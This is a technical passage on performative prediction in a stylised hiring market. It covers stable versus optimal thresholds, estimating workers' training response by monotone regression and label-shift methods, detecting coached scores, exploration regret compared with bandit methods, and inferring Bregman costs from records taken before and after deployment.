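π(θ)(1 − θ²) − 2(1 − π(θ))(1 − θ)² = 2(1 − θ)²(3θ − 1 − θ²).

| Threshold θ | Chance of a job if skilled | Chance of a job if unskilled | Share who train | Firm's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.32 | −0.563 |
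| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.125 |
| 0.575 | 0.669 | 0.181 | 0.489 | 0.142 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.061 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The performative optimum is θ ≈ 0.575. At this threshold the firm hires some people on whom it expects to lose money. An applicant who scores just above 0.575 has a 56 per cent chance of being skilled, and the firm needs 67 per cent to break even. Hiring them still pays, because workers have more reason to train when that score can get them a job.

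A firm that simply retrains misses this effect because it takes the current share π of workers who train as given. It sets the threshold where a marginal hire breaks even, at θ = 2(1 − π)/(2 − π). It therefore raises the threshold from 0.575 to 0.677, expecting its net gain to rise from 0.142 to 0.158. But the share of workers who train then falls from 48.9 to 43.8 per cent, and the net gain falls to 0.120. The firm responds to the weaker pool by raising the threshold to 0.720, and further retraining raises it to 0.747 and then 0.767. The only performatively stable threshold is 1, at which no workers train and the firm makes no hires.

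The decline is slow because, when the threshold is near 1, each round closes only a tiny fraction of the remaining distance. The threshold is about 0.83 after ten rounds and 0.93 after a hundred. By the tenth round, each retraining moves the threshold by less than 0.01, so the firm could easily think it had settled. But the firm's net gain is by then 0.047, a third of what it could have.

The example also shows why a predictor of skill goes out of date even though the test never changes. With a threshold of 0.5, half the workers train, and someone who scores 0.6 has a 60 per cent chance of being skilled. If the threshold is 0.9 instead, only 18 per cent train, and a worker with the same score has a 25 per cent chance of being skilled.

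### Testing the assumption

If the firm records who trained, it can test the reverse causal assumption directly. Trained workers should have the same distribution of scores under every threshold, and so should untrained workers.

If it records only scores, a weaker test remains. The density of scores in the whole pool is

2(1 − π) + (4π − 2)x,

which is a straight line in x for every value of π. Suppose some applicants can nudge their scores up to the threshold, as strategic classification predicts. Their scores would then pile up just above θ, and no mixture of the two groups produces such a spike. Without knowing the shape of either group's distribution, the firm can still compare three thresholds. If there are only two actions and two of the pools differ, the third must be a weighted average of them, possibly with a negative weight.

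A pool of applicants can pass this test even when the assumption is false. If coaching gives some unskilled applicants exactly the scores of skilled ones, the pool is still a mixture of the same two score distributions. A firm that estimated the share of skilled applicants from the scores would overestimate it, and would discover the error only by observing how its hires perform.

The assumption can fail without any gaming, because the workers who train under one threshold may differ from those who train under another. Suppose workers with low training costs are also better at tests, so that a trained worker with cost c scores 0.8 − 0.4c on average. At a threshold of 0.9, only workers with costs below 0.18 train, and their average score is 0.76. At a threshold of 0.5, workers with costs up to 0.5 train, and their average score is 0.70. Training has the same effect on each worker in both cases,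 but D(X | A) changes. The assumption therefore requires training costs to be independent of scores among workers who take the same action.

A finer list of actions can help, for example one that separates strong and weak test-takers who train. Bracale and colleagues suggest looking for an action variable that captures everything relevant about θ. They also note that every distribution map fits the reverse causal form if the action is the whole record, A = (X, Y). The second factor is then trivial and the first is the distribution map itself, so the model gives the firm no help in learning it. Short of that extreme, each action added to the list makes the assumption more likely to hold but leaves another share to estimate.

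### How general random costs are

Bracale and colleagues model the shares with a microfoundation in which each person takes the action with the largest B_a(θ) − C_a. Here B_a(θ) is the benefit of action a under model θ, and C_a is its cost, which varies randomly from person to person. They assume the benefits are known, so only the distribution of costs has to be estimated. The next section explains how to estimate it from several deployments.

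Bracale and colleagues argue that the model is not limited to people who weigh costs against benefits, because random costs make it "completely general" within the reverse causal setting. Two people with identical records can act differently if their costs differ, so costs can represent habit, whim or ignorance. Lemma 2.5 supports this claim formally. With two actions, it assumes that the share of workers who train is G(B₁ − B₀) for some fixed increasing function G. The proof sets the cost of not training to zero and takes G as the cumulative distribution of training costs. The share of workers whose training cost is below the benefit, B₁ − B₀, then equals the share assumed to train.

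The restriction comes from the assumption about G. In the hiring market, the benefit of training is 0.32 at thresholds of both 0.2 and 0.8, so under the model, the same share of workers trains at both. If 40 per cent trained at 0.2 and 25 per cent at 0.8, no distribution of costs could reproduce both figures.

Such a difference is quite plausible. Training raises the chance of a job from 64 to 96 per cent at 0.2, and from 4 to 36 per cent at 0.8. People who place extra value on near-certainty would train more readily in the first case. There is some laboratory evidence for this behaviour. Carlin, Kidd and Pot (2007), in *Some Experimental Evidence on the Coate and Loury Model of Affirmative Action*, found that a certainty effect led participants to invest more than the theory predicted, which moved them away from one of its two equilibria.

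Bracale and colleagues also argue that the estimated costs correct any error in the firm's benefit function, but this is true only if the function ranks the thresholds correctly. A firm that believes the wage is 2 when it is really 1 will estimate costs at twice their true size and still predict the right shares. But to fit shares of 40 per cent at a threshold of 0.2 and 25 per cent at 0.8, the firm would need a benefit function that is higher at 0.2 than at 0.8. It could fit any curve by setting the benefit equal to the share who train and making costs uniform between 0 and 1, but it would have to know the curve already. Fixing the benefit function in advance is therefore a substantive assumption, which the firm can test by deploying both thresholds.

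With three or more actions, each action's share can rise with its advantage over the others even if no fixed distribution of costs could produce those shares. Suppose workers choose between no course, a short course and a long one, and the distribution of their costs is fixed. If a slightly larger benefit from the long course draws 2 per cent of workers away from the short one, the same small increase for the short course must draw about 2 per cent away from the long one. This is because the people who switch in both cases are those who were almost indifferent between the two courses. Shares can rise with benefits without this symmetry, so if the lemma assumes only rising shares, its conclusion is too strong for more than two actions.

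Even if the cost model is correct, the data may not determine the full cost distribution. Lemma 2.5 guarantees a unique cost distribution only if the deployed models can produce every possible combination of shares. In the hiring market, the incentive to train never exceeds 0.5, so the firm cannot learn how costs above 0.5 are distributed. Suppose half the workers have costs spread uniformly between 0 and 0.5 and the other half could not afford training at any wage. The firm would see the same shares as in the original market at every threshold. The two markets therefore have the same distribution map while the wage stays at 1, and the ambiguity does no harm. But if the firm doubled the wage and set the threshold at 0.5, everyone would train in the original market and only half would in the other.

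### Effects on employers and workers

In the hiring market above, a firm that anticipates how workers will respond does better than one that retrains, and more workers become skilled. Somerstep and colleagues prove a more general version of this result for high wages. They assume that at some threshold the wage is high enough that every worker trains, and that a skilled hire is worth sufficiently more than an unskilled hire costs. Under these assumptions, every performatively optimal policy produces a larger skilled share than any stable policy, and the employer's gain is at least 1 + δ times as large, where δ is a lower bound on how much skill raises the chance of a job at that threshold. The pattern also occurs in markets that the theorem doesn't cover, since the hiring market above does not meet these conditions: at a wage of 1, no more than half the workers train at any threshold.

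They state a similar result on skill for low wages, but it is too broad because it allows any wage above zero. If the wage is so low that at most one worker in a thousand trains, and the test distinguishes skilled from unskilled workers only moderately well, the employer may lose money on average at every threshold below 1. Hiring nobody is then both optimal and stable, so the skilled share is zero under either policy.

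The results on equity concern two groups of workers with the same costs and test scores, for whom the employer may set different thresholds. Suppose that in the hiring market an unskilled hire costs the firm 1 instead of 2, which makes two thresholds stable, 0.5 and 1. The firm could set 0.5 for one group, in which half the workers would train, and 1 for the other, in which nobody would train or be hired. Its beliefs about both groups would be correct, and retraining on the resulting data would not change either threshold. The optimal threshold is 0.5 for both groups, so a firm that anticipates the workers' response would treat them alike.

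Somerstep and colleagues prove that this can happen on a larger scale. They consider markets where some threshold separates skilled from unskilled workers almost perfectly, wages are high, and a firm gains as much from a skilled hire as it loses from an unskilled one. In these markets, the two groups have nearly the same share of skilled workers under any optimal pair of policies, but in some of them the shares can differ by almost 1 under a stable pair. In their proof, as in the example, the disadvantaged group faces a threshold of 1. Such stability can be fragile. If the firm in the example hired applicants from the excluded group who scored above 0.99, a few members of that group would train, and retraining would lower the threshold to about 0.5 within ten rounds.

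A policy that leads more workers to train can leave workers worse off on average. Somerstep and colleagues mention the extreme case in which unskilled hires cost the employer nothing. An employer that takes the skilled share as given then hires everyone, so nobody trains. With the scores and costs of the hiring market, every worker earns 1 and the firm gains nothing. At the optimal threshold of 0.39, 48 per cent of workers train and the firm's net gain is 0.40, but workers earn 0.60 on average and spend 0.11 of that on training. In the original market, where a retraining employer ends up hiring nobody, the optimal policy raises the average worker's wage minus training cost from 0 to 0.30. Whether workers gain from the optimal policy therefore depends on whether a retraining employer would have ended up too strict or too lenient.

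Somerstep and colleagues simulated a richer labour market, in which skill varies by degree and the cost of training grows with the square of the improvement. They found that workers were mostly worse off under the optimal policy than under the stable one. With a flat wage, more workers were skilled enough to earn the employer a profit under the optimal policy, but workers' average welfare (expected wages minus training costs) was lower.

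They then let competition between employers set wages, gave the two groups different training costs, and made the value of hiring from one group depend on how many the employer hired from the other. Optimal policies still usually produced more skill and less welfare than stable ones, although the advantage in skill disappeared for some forms of the employer's production. Optimal policies also lost their advantage in equity, producing about as much discrimination as stable ones.

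Laboratory work also suggests that discrimination depends on how groups interact. An experiment by de Haan, Offerman and Sloof (2011) found no systematic discrimination in the standard Coate-Loury market, where the groups don't compete. Their theory predicts that equal treatment is no longer a stable equilibrium when workers from different groups compete.

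## Estimating how people act from several deployed models

The firm in the hiring market still needs the curve that gives the share of workers who train at each threshold. Bracale and colleagues estimate this curve by trying several thresholds and using the cost model to fill in the rest. Their method has four steps:

1. Deploy M different models and record the share of people who take each action under each one.
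2. For each model, compute how much more benefit one action brings than the other. In the hiring market this is the incentive to train, which is the wage times the increase in a worker's chance of a job.
3. Fit a curve to the shares as a function of the incentive, on the condition that the share never falls as the incentive rises.
4. For a model that nobody has tried, compute its incentive, read the share off the curve, and mix the old records of trained and untrained workers in that proportion.

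The condition on the curve comes from the cost model, in which the share who train is F(b), the proportion of workers with costs below the incentive b. The fitted curve minimises

Σₘ nₘ (F(bₘ) − π̂ₘ)²

over all increasing functions F. Here bₘ is the incentive under model m, nₘ is the number of workers the firm observed under it, and π̂ₘ is the share of them who trained. Statisticians call this monotone or isotonic regression. It requires no assumption about the shape of the cost distribution.

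### Five thresholds in the hiring market

Suppose the firm tries five thresholds, with incentives from 0.1 to 0.5, and observes the same number of workers under each. The true shares below come from the original market, where costs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

| Threshold | Incentive | True share | Observed share | Fitted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.947 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
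| 0.887 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 0.816 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| 0.724 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| 0.500 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

Under the cost model, the drop from 0.33 to 0.29 must be noise. The standard algorithm for monotone regression, pool-adjacent-violators, replaces the two shares with their average, 0.31, and leaves the others unchanged. If the firm had observed three times as many workers at 0.3 as at 0.4, the weighted average would be 0.32.

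Pooling reduces the sum of squared errors from 0.0142 to 0.0094. If the true curve is increasing, the monotone fit's weighted squared error at the deployed models is never larger than that of the raw shares. But individual estimates can still be poor, and the one at 0.4 is 0.09 too low. The fitted curve is also flat between 0.3 and 0.4, as though no worker had a training cost in that range.

For untried models, Mösching and Dümbgen (2019), in *Monotone Least Squares and Isotonic Quantiles*, suggest drawing straight lines between the tried points and using a constant beyond them. At a threshold of 0.575 the incentive is 0.489, and the line between the last two points gives a share of 0.496, compared with a true share of 0.489. The firm can now estimate its net gain at every threshold, and the estimate is highest at 0.536. Deploying that threshold would bring a gain of 0.138, compared with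 0.142 at the true optimum. The error at 0.4 does little harm here because the best thresholds have incentives close to 0.5.

Every incentive below 0.5 occurs at two thresholds, one on each side of 0.5, so the firm can choose the more profitable one. Thresholds of 0.2 and 0.8 both give an incentive of 0.32, but the firm loses 0.563 per applicant at 0.2 and gains 0.061 at 0.8. If workers respond only to the incentive, the firm can learn how many would train at 0.2 by trying 0.8.

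The saving depends on that assumption. Suppose again that 40 per cent of workers train at 0.2 and 25 per cent at 0.8. A firm that tries only 0.8 cannot tell that its estimate for 0.2 is wrong. If it tries both with equal samples, it can see the problem from the gap between the raw shares, but the fitted share will still be 32.5 per cent at both, however large the samples are.

### Recovering unseen actions from scores

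A firm often can't tell which applicants have trained. For this case, Bracale and colleagues adapt a method from *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018). The method was designed for problems where the shares of the classes change but the distribution of features within each class stays the same. In one example, a clinic trains a model to detect pneumonia when 0.1 per cent of patients have it, and some months later the model flags 5 per cent of patients. The true rate is probably not 5 per cent, because the model makes mistakes, but the clinic can estimate it from the model's known error rates.

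The firm can do the same with a score of 0.5, which 75 per cent of skilled workers and 25 per cent of unskilled workers exceed. (This cutoff is only for measurement and need not be the hiring threshold.) If 45 per cent of this year's applicants exceed it, the skilled share s satisfies

0.75s + 0.25(1 − s) = 0.45,

so s = (0.45 − 0.25)/(0.75 − 0.25) = 0.40. Vaz, Izbicki and Stern (2018), in *Quantification Under Prior Probability Shift*, call this a ratio estimator. Epidemiologists used a form of it for screening tests in the 1960s, and *Graph-Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry* (2025) still starts from the same equations.

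If the firm used the pass rate as its estimate of the skilled share, it would underestimate how strongly workers respond. As the skilled share rises from 10 to 50 per cent, the pass rate rises only from 30 to 50 per cent, so the firm would measure half of the true change.

The estimates are noisier when the firm can't see actions. Dividing by 0.5 doubles the sampling error in the pass rate, and at a skilled share of 40 per cent the firm needs about four times as many workers for the same precision as if it could see who had trained. Using the average score instead of the pass rate, with averages of 2/3 for skilled workers and 1/3 for unskilled ones, reduces this to about three times as many. Vaz and colleagues similarly found that graded predictions gave better estimates than yes-or-no predictions in essentially all cases on five real datasets whose class shares they had altered.

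With several actions, the firm solves a system of equations, using a pass rate or average for each action on several measures. Lipton and colleagues prove an error bound that grows as the smallest singular value of the system's matrix shrinks. This singular value measures how well the features distinguish the actions. If two actions produce the same features, the value is zero and the method fails.

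The old records also limit accuracy. Vaz and colleagues prove that the smaller of two samples, the old records with known classes and the new ones without, limits how accurate any estimator can be. Bracale and colleagues avoid this difficulty by assuming the firm knows the score distributions exactly. A mistake in those distributions would bias the estimates for every deployment in the same direction. If the firm believes that 30 per cent of unskilled workers pass, when only 25 per cent do, it will estimate a true share of skilled workers of 40 per cent as 33 and one of 50 per cent as 44. These estimates still rise with the incentive, so monotone regression can't correct them.

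### Detecting a change in the scores

The calculation fails if workers who take the same action begin to score differently. Suppose coaching has raised the pass rate of unskilled workers from 25 to 35 per cent. An overall pass rate of 45 per cent then means a skilled share of

(0.45 − 0.35)/(0.75 − 0.35) = 0.25,

but the firm, using the old rates, still calculates 0.40. If it hires everyone who scores above 0.5, it will expect 67 per cent of its hires to be skilled and find that only 42 per cent are.

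The full distribution of scores can reveal the problem before anyone is hired. Suppose that coaching lifts 10 in every 100 unskilled workers from scores between 0.4 and 0.5 to scores between 0.5 and 0.6. The firm can repeat its calculation at other cutoffs:

| Cutoff | Skilled workers above it, old data | Unskilled workers above it, old data | All applicants above it now | Estimated skilled share |
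|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 84% | 36% | 48% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 25% | 45% | 40% |
| 0.6 | 64% | 16% | 28% | 25% |

If the old distributions still held, all three cutoffs would give the same estimate of the share, apart from sampling noise. Vaz and colleagues test this formally. They find the share for which a mixture of the two old distributions comes closest to the new one, measure the remaining gap, and simulate how large a gap chance would produce. In the example, the best mixture still differs from the observed cumulative distribution by about 3.7 percentage points at some scores. The firm would need roughly a thousand applicants to distinguish that gap from chance.

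For records with many features, Lipton and colleagues suggest a similar check. The analyst reweights the old records to match the estimated shares and compares them with the new records. If the assumption is approximately true, the two sets should differ by no more than sampling error.

Coaching that gives unskilled workers exactly the scores of skilled ones still can't be detected. If a fifth of unskilled workers are coached this way, the unskilled pass rate is again 35 per cent, but every cutoff now gives the same estimate, 40 per cent. In simulations by Vaz and colleagues, the test gave false alarms at the intended rate of 5 per cent and usually had high power, but its power dropped when the new scores happened to match a mixture of the old ones.

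The firm needs to observe some actions directly to catch such cases. By checking the skills of 100 randomly chosen applicants, it could estimate the true share of 25 per cent with a standard error of about 4 points, which is small enough to reveal an error of 15 points. Vaz and colleagues also show how to combine such a sample with the ratio estimate. When the two estimates are about equally accurate, combining them divides the error by roughly √2. The firm should compare them first, because if coaching has biased the ratio estimate, the average will be biased too.

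If the firm records more about each worker, it can make a weaker assumption. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) assumes only that features stay the same among people with the same class and the same value of some other recorded characteristic. In its medical example, the feature is the intensity of symptoms, the class is whether the patient has the disease, and the other characteristic is age. If schooling explains why workers with low training costs also do better at tests, the firm could estimate a separate curve for each level of schooling, though each estimate would use only part of its sample.

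### How quickly the estimate improves

For the case in which the firm observes actions, Bracale and colleagues derive a convergence rate from a theorem of Mösching and Dümbgen. If the share can rise by at most K times the rise in the incentive, the largest error in the fitted curve, away from the ends of its range, shrinks at the rate

(log n / n)^(1/3),

where n is the total number of workers. Apart from the logarithm, halving the error takes eight times as many workers.

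The power of one third comes from balancing two errors. To estimate the share at incentive b, the method in effect averages over workers whose incentives lie within some distance h of b. Their true shares can differ from F(b) by up to Kh. The average covers about nh workers, so its sampling noise is about 1/√(nh). Widening h increases the first error and reduces the second. They balance when h is about n^(−1/3), and the total error is then also about n^(−1/3). For a rougher curve, which may rise by as much as Kh^α over a distance h, the error is about n^(−α/(2α + 1)). Bracale and colleagues state this result for α below 1, which would exclude the n^(−1/3) rate they use later, but the original theorem also covers α = 1.

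The estimate depends on the number of models as well as the number of workers, n. More workers under the same five thresholds would make the estimates of those five shares precise, but would give no information about the shares at incentives in between. The theorem requires the gaps between the tried incentives to shrink as n grows, to at most (log n / n)^(1/3) up to a constant factor. For a million workers this is 0.024, so the firm would need about twenty different incentives between 0 and 0.5.

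The exclusion of the ends also matters in the hiring market. The firm most needs the curve at its best threshold, 0.575, where the incentive is 0.489. This is just below the maximum of 0.5, where the guarantee is weakest.

Bracale and colleagues have no corresponding theorem for unseen actions, so they tested that case in a simulation. They classified workers as skilled or unskilled from their scores and converted the results into shares. They then fitted two increasing curves, one by isotonic regression and the other with a smooth quadratic spline. The spline came closer to the true cost distribution, which was smooth.

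### A parametric shortcut

Assuming a formula for the costs speeds up learning. If training costs follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the share who train is Φ((b − μ)/σ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Applying the inverse of Φ to both sides gives a straight line:

Φ⁻¹(share) = b/σ − μ/σ.

The firm can therefore fit a probit model by transforming its observed shares and running an ordinary regression on the incentives. The slope estimates 1/σ, and the incentive at which the line crosses zero estimates μ.

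The five observed shares above give a slope of 2.81, so σ is about 0.36 and μ about 0.52. The fitted shares are 0.12, 0.19, 0.27, 0.37 and 0.48. At 0.4, the fitted share of 0.37 is a much better estimate than the 0.31 from monotone regression, because the line is fitted to all five points.

Bracale and colleagues' appendix on this method mislabels the slope as an estimate of σ and then uses it to calculate μ. A firm that followed the printed formulas would get σ = 2.81 and μ = 2.01. It would predict that raising the incentive from 0.1 to 0.5 increases the trained share from 25 to 30 per cent, whereas the correct fit gives an increase from 12 to 48 per cent. The appendix also gives the convergence rate as √M, where it must mean that the error is proportional to 1/√M.

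At that rate, halving the error takes four times as many models. But each model needs a reasonable number of workers, because the transformation turns a share of zero into minus infinity and noise in small shares doesn't average out. The normal curve is also wrong for the hiring market, where costs are uniform. It predicts that 7 per cent of workers would train with no incentive, and more data would not remove this kind of error.

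### More than two actions

With three or more actions, the share of people who take action a depends on the difference in benefit between a and each alternative. Bracale and colleagues fit a function for each action that never falls when any of these differences rises, and require the shares to add up to one under every deployed model. This fitting problem is a convex quadratic program, which a computer can solve efficiently.

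Monotonicity gives fewer predictions when there are more than two actions. With two actions, one of any two models has the larger incentive, so the firm always knows which should have the larger share. With three actions, one model may make the long course more attractive than the other model does relative to no course, but less attractive relative to the short course. Monotonicity then gives no prediction for the long course. If the benefits of all actions are independent random draws from the same distribution, the chance that two models are comparable for a given action is 2 divided by the number of actions, which is two thirds for three actions and one fifth for ten.

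The fit also doesn't impose the symmetry between actions that a fixed cost distribution requires, unless the analyst adds it. Shares that are fitted separately may not add up to one for models the firm hasn't tried.

Bracale and colleagues simulated this case with 500 models that had random benefits, and drew the costs independently from a standard normal distribution. They added normal noise, with its parameter set to 0.1, to the true shares, truncated the results to between 0 and 1, and repeated the simulation ten times. They estimated the share for every action except the last, which got the remainder so that the shares summed to 1. They measured the squared error at the same models that supplied the data, so the simulation tests how well the method removes noise, not how well it predicts the response to an untried model.

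### Which models to deploy

With two actions, choosing which models to try comes down to choosing incentives. Bracale and colleagues draw them at random and ask which density d(b) gives the most accurate curve. If the variance of the fitted curve at b is σ²(b)/d(b), where σ(b) now stands for the noise level of a share observed at b, the total variance is

∫ σ²(b)/d(b) db.

This is smallest when d(b) is proportional to σ(b), so incentives with twice the noise should have twice the density of models.

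For a given number of workers, the standard error of an estimated share F(b) is proportional to √(F(b)(1 − F(b))), which is largest when half the workers train. In the hiring market, the best design therefore puts about 25 per cent of models at incentives above 0.4 and 10 per cent below 0.1, whereas a uniform design would put 20 per cent in each range. The best design's total variance is only about 7 per cent lower than the uniform design's.

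The firm can't calculate this density in advance because it depends on the unknown F. Zhao and Yao (2012), in *Sequential Design for Nonparametric Inference*, proposed updating the curve and the density alternately. In their tests this was more efficient than a uniform design and came close to the unknown optimum. Bracale and colleagues divide the deployments into episodes, each twice as long as the one before, such as 10, 20, 40 and 80 models. They draw the first 10 incentives uniformly. After each episode they re-estimate F and the noise level, update the density, and draw the next episode's incentives from it.

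Within an episode, the draws are independent and come from one density, so standard convergence theorems apply. But each estimate uses only the latest episode, so after 150 models in the example, the final curve is based on only the last 80. Bracale and colleagues prove that the loss of efficiency relative to the best design shrinks to zero as fast as the estimated density approaches the best one. The loss also approached zero in simulations with three cost distributions.

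There are two difficulties in applying this design to monotone regression:

- *The density can fall to zero.* If no workers train at a low incentive in one episode, the estimated noise there is zero, and the firm will draw no more models there. The convergence theorem requires a density that stays above some positive level. Drawing a small fraction of models uniformly would fix this.
- *The rule comes from a different method.* *Sequential Design for the Nonparametric* reports a 1984 result by Hans-Georg Müller on kernel regression, which averages nearby observations. When the averaging window has the same width everywhere and the noise is constant, a uniform design is best. When the width adapts to the curve, the best design also depends on the curve's shape. Monotone regression adapts in this way, pooling over wide stretches where the curve is flat and narrow ones where it is steep, so noise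 alone shouldn't determine the design.

### The cost of exploring

Trying bad thresholds costs the firm money, and an accurate curve is useful only if the firm then uses it. The usual measure is regret, the sum over all M deployments of how much worse each one did than the performative optimum. Bracale and colleagues split each episode into two parts. They first explore by drawing models as described above, then repeatedly deploy the model that would be best if the estimated curve were true.

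The best split follows from a short calculation. Take an episode of L deployments, of which L^a explore:

- Losses are bounded, so each exploratory deployment adds at most a constant, and together they add at most about L^a.
- After exploration, the largest error in the curve is about L^(−aη), where η is the convergence rate. The error in the estimated risk is proportional to this, and so is the regret of each later deployment.
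- There are at most L later deployments, which add about L^(1−aη).

Increasing a makes the first total larger and the second smaller. The two are of the same order when a = 1 − aη, so a = 1/(1 + η), and the regret of the episode is about L^(1/(1+η)). Because the episodes double in length, the last one dominates the sum, and the total regret is about M^(1/(1+η)) up to a logarithmic factor. For monotone regression, η = 1/3, so a = 3/4 and the total regret is about M^(3/4).

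For a single episode of 10,000 deployments, this means 1,000 exploratory ones. If all the constants are 1, the exploratory deployments add 1,000 to the regret and the other 9,000 add 0.1 each, for a total of 1,900. Exploring 5,000 times would raise the total to about 5,300. Exploring only 100 times would raise it to about 2,200, because each later deployment would then add 0.215.

Average regret per deployment falls only as M^(−1/4), so halving it takes sixteen times as many deployments. This is slow for a platform that can deploy a few dozen models a year, and slower still for an employer who must wait for workers to finish training before measuring each share. With a correct parametric formula, η would be 1/2 and total regret would grow as M^(2/3).

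### Comparison with bandit methods

Jagadeesan and colleagues minimise regret without a cost model. They treat the task as a bandit problem, where each model is like a slot machine and a gambler learns which machine pays best by playing them. After each deployment, their learner uses the records and the map's ε-sensitivity to put upper and lower bounds on the performative risk of other models, as in the coin example. It discards any model whose lower bound exceeds the best candidate's upper bound, often without having deployed anything near it.

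Their regret after M deployments is about M^((d+1)/(d+2)), where d measures how many models are nearly optimal. It takes about r^(−d) models to cover a d-dimensional region at a spacing of r, and about r^(−2) deployments to estimate each model's risk to accuracy r. Each deployment adds about r to the regret, so M ≈ r^(−(d+2)) deployments add about r^(−(d+1)), which equals M^((d+1)/(d+2)).

The quantity d is called the zooming dimension. It is at most the number of parameters in θ, but can be smaller because the learner explores closely only near the optimum. *Bandits and Experts in Metric Spaces* (2013) includes examples in which it is half the ordinary dimension, or zero. The table ignores constants and logarithms:

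| Zooming dimension d | Bandit regret | Bandit regret for M = 10,000 | Monotone regression for M = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | M^(2/3) | 464 | 1,000 |
| 2 | M^(3/4) | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 | M^(4/5) | 1,585 | 1,000 |
| 10 | M^(11/12) | 4,642 | 1,000 |

Bracale and colleagues also consider smoother estimators such as splines, for which η = β/(2β + 1), where β is the smoothness of the cost distribution. The regret is then M^((2β+1)/(3β+1)), which has a smaller exponent than the bandit regret exactly when β(d − 1) is greater than 1. They say their rate is lower whenever β is at least 1 and d is at least 2, but at β = 1 and d = 2 both exponents are 3/4. When d is 1, the bandit exponent is smaller for every β. This applies to the hiring market, where the model's only parameter is the threshold.

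For larger models, the plug-in method has an advantage because it assumes that workers respond to only one number, the incentive to train, even if the hiring rule is a neural network with millions of parameters.

A bandit learner could use the same assumption. If workers' costs are spread smoothly enough, two rules with similar incentives produce similar data even if their parameters are far apart. The learner could then measure the distance between rules by the difference in their incentives, so it would have to cover only a line. This argument relies on a remark by Jagadeesan and colleagues that their analysis also works when losses are bounded and the map changes gradually in total variation, a measure of how much probability differs between two distributions. With d equal to 1, the regret would be about M^(2/3), lower than the M^(3/4) of monotone regression. This result appears in neither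 paper. The regret is lower because the bandit learner stops trying models once they are known to be poor, while the plug-in method continues to explore the whole range of incentives in every episode.

The two methods also require different knowledge. The main theorem of Jagadeesan and colleagues requires the loss to change gradually with the data but not with the model, although Bracale and colleagues describe the bandit bound as requiring both. The bandit method also needs a known limit on how fast the map can change. The plug-in method needs the correct benefit function and the distribution of records for each action. If workers respond to something other than the assumed incentive, the error in the fitted curve may never vanish, and regret can grow in proportion to M.

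## Inferring costs by comparing data before and after deployment

*Microfoundation Inference for Strategic Prediction* (Bracale, Somerstep and colleagues, 2025) estimates how people respond when they can adjust their attributes continuously, as a borrower can by paying off any amount of debt to improve a credit score. Workers in the hiring market, by contrast, choose from a short list of actions. The method compares records from before and after a deployment, and it doesn't require matching them by person.

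In their microfoundation, as in strategic classification, someone with attributes z before deployment moves to

T_θ(z) = the z′ with the largest B_θ(z′) − c(z, z′).

Here B_θ is the benefit, c is the cost, and T_θ is the response map. If P is the distribution of attributes before deployment, D(θ) is the distribution that results when everyone in P moves according to T_θ. Bracale and colleagues assume that the bank knows the benefit, which is often the model's output or a wage that the firm sets, and they estimate the cost.

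### Why a few deployments cannot reveal an arbitrary cost

Suppose x measures a borrower's savings, the benefit is θx, and everybody's savings rise by 0.5 after the bank deploys θ = 1. At the best choice, marginal cost equals marginal benefit, which is θ, so the marginal cost at a move of 0.5 must be 1. The bank learns nothing about the marginal cost at moves of any other size. All three cost functions below fit its data, but they imply very different responses to θ = 2.

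| Cost of raising savings by Δ | Rise at θ = 1 | Rise at θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Δ² | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1.33Δ³ | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| 0.94Δ^1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |

More deployments help only a little, even with unlimited records. For each starting point, a deployment reveals one destination and the slope of the cost there, but the slopes between the observed destinations stay unknown. *Nonlinear Inverse Optimal Transport* (González-Sanz, Groppe and Munk, 2023) studies the related problem of inferring a cost from pairs of distributions and the lowest total cost of turning one into the other. Its sufficient conditions include an open set of distributions, which no finite number of deployments can provide.

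### Costs built from a single function

Bracale and colleagues therefore restrict the cost to a Bregman divergence, which has the form

c(z, z′) = φ(z′) − φ(z) − ∇φ(z)ᵀ(z′ − z),

where φ is a strictly convex function called the potential. This is the height of φ at z′ above the tangent drawn at z. With φ(x) = (m/2)x², it is the quadratic cost (m/2)(x′ − x)², which much of the literature assumes. With φ(x) = x log x, the marginal cost is log(x′/x), so it depends on the proportional change, and a benefit of 0.1x would lead everyone to raise x by 10.5 per cent.

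The restriction helps because it makes the marginal cost of reaching z′ from z equal to ∇φ(z′) − ∇φ(z). The bank then has to learn only ∇φ, a function of one point, instead of an unknown function of two, so what it learns from a person who passes through a point also applies to people who start there.

The class excludes some ordinary costs, although Bracale and colleagues regard it as broad. The second and third costs in the table aren't Bregman divergences, because the only Bregman divergences that depend solely on the distance moved are quadratic. The class also excludes a fixed fee for making any change. The marginal cost of a Bregman divergence is zero at the starting point, so everyone who gains anything from a higher x will raise it at least slightly. The model is wrong if many borrowers leave their savings exactly as they were.

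### Matching two sets of records

At the best choice, marginal cost equals marginal benefit. This is the first-order condition, and for a Bregman cost it is

∇φ(T_θ(z)) − ∇φ(z) = ∇B_θ(T_θ(z)).

Moving the terms that involve the destination to one side gives

∇φ(T_θ(z)) − ∇B_θ(T_θ(z)) = ∇φ(z).

The left side depends only on a person's record after deployment, and the right side only on the same person's record before it. If φ is the true potential, then ∇φ(z′) − ∇B_θ(z′), computed for every record collected after deployment, has the same distribution as ∇φ(z), computed for every record from before. The bank can check whether the two distributions match without linking individuals, and it can search for a φ that makes them match.

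In the savings example, the first-order condition with quadratic cost is θ = m(x′ − x), so everyone shifts x by θ/m. If the bank observes a shift of 0.5 at θ = 1, it can infer that m = 2 and predict a shift of 1 at θ = 2.

The derivation requires a benefit that changes smoothly. Suppose instead that the bank lends to anyone with savings of at least 10, that a loan is worth 1, and that m is still 2. Everyone with savings between 9 and 10 then moves to exactly 10, and nobody else moves. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, argue that perfectly informed, rational people would respond this abruptly, but that such responses often don't appear in real data.

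### The optimal-transport algorithm

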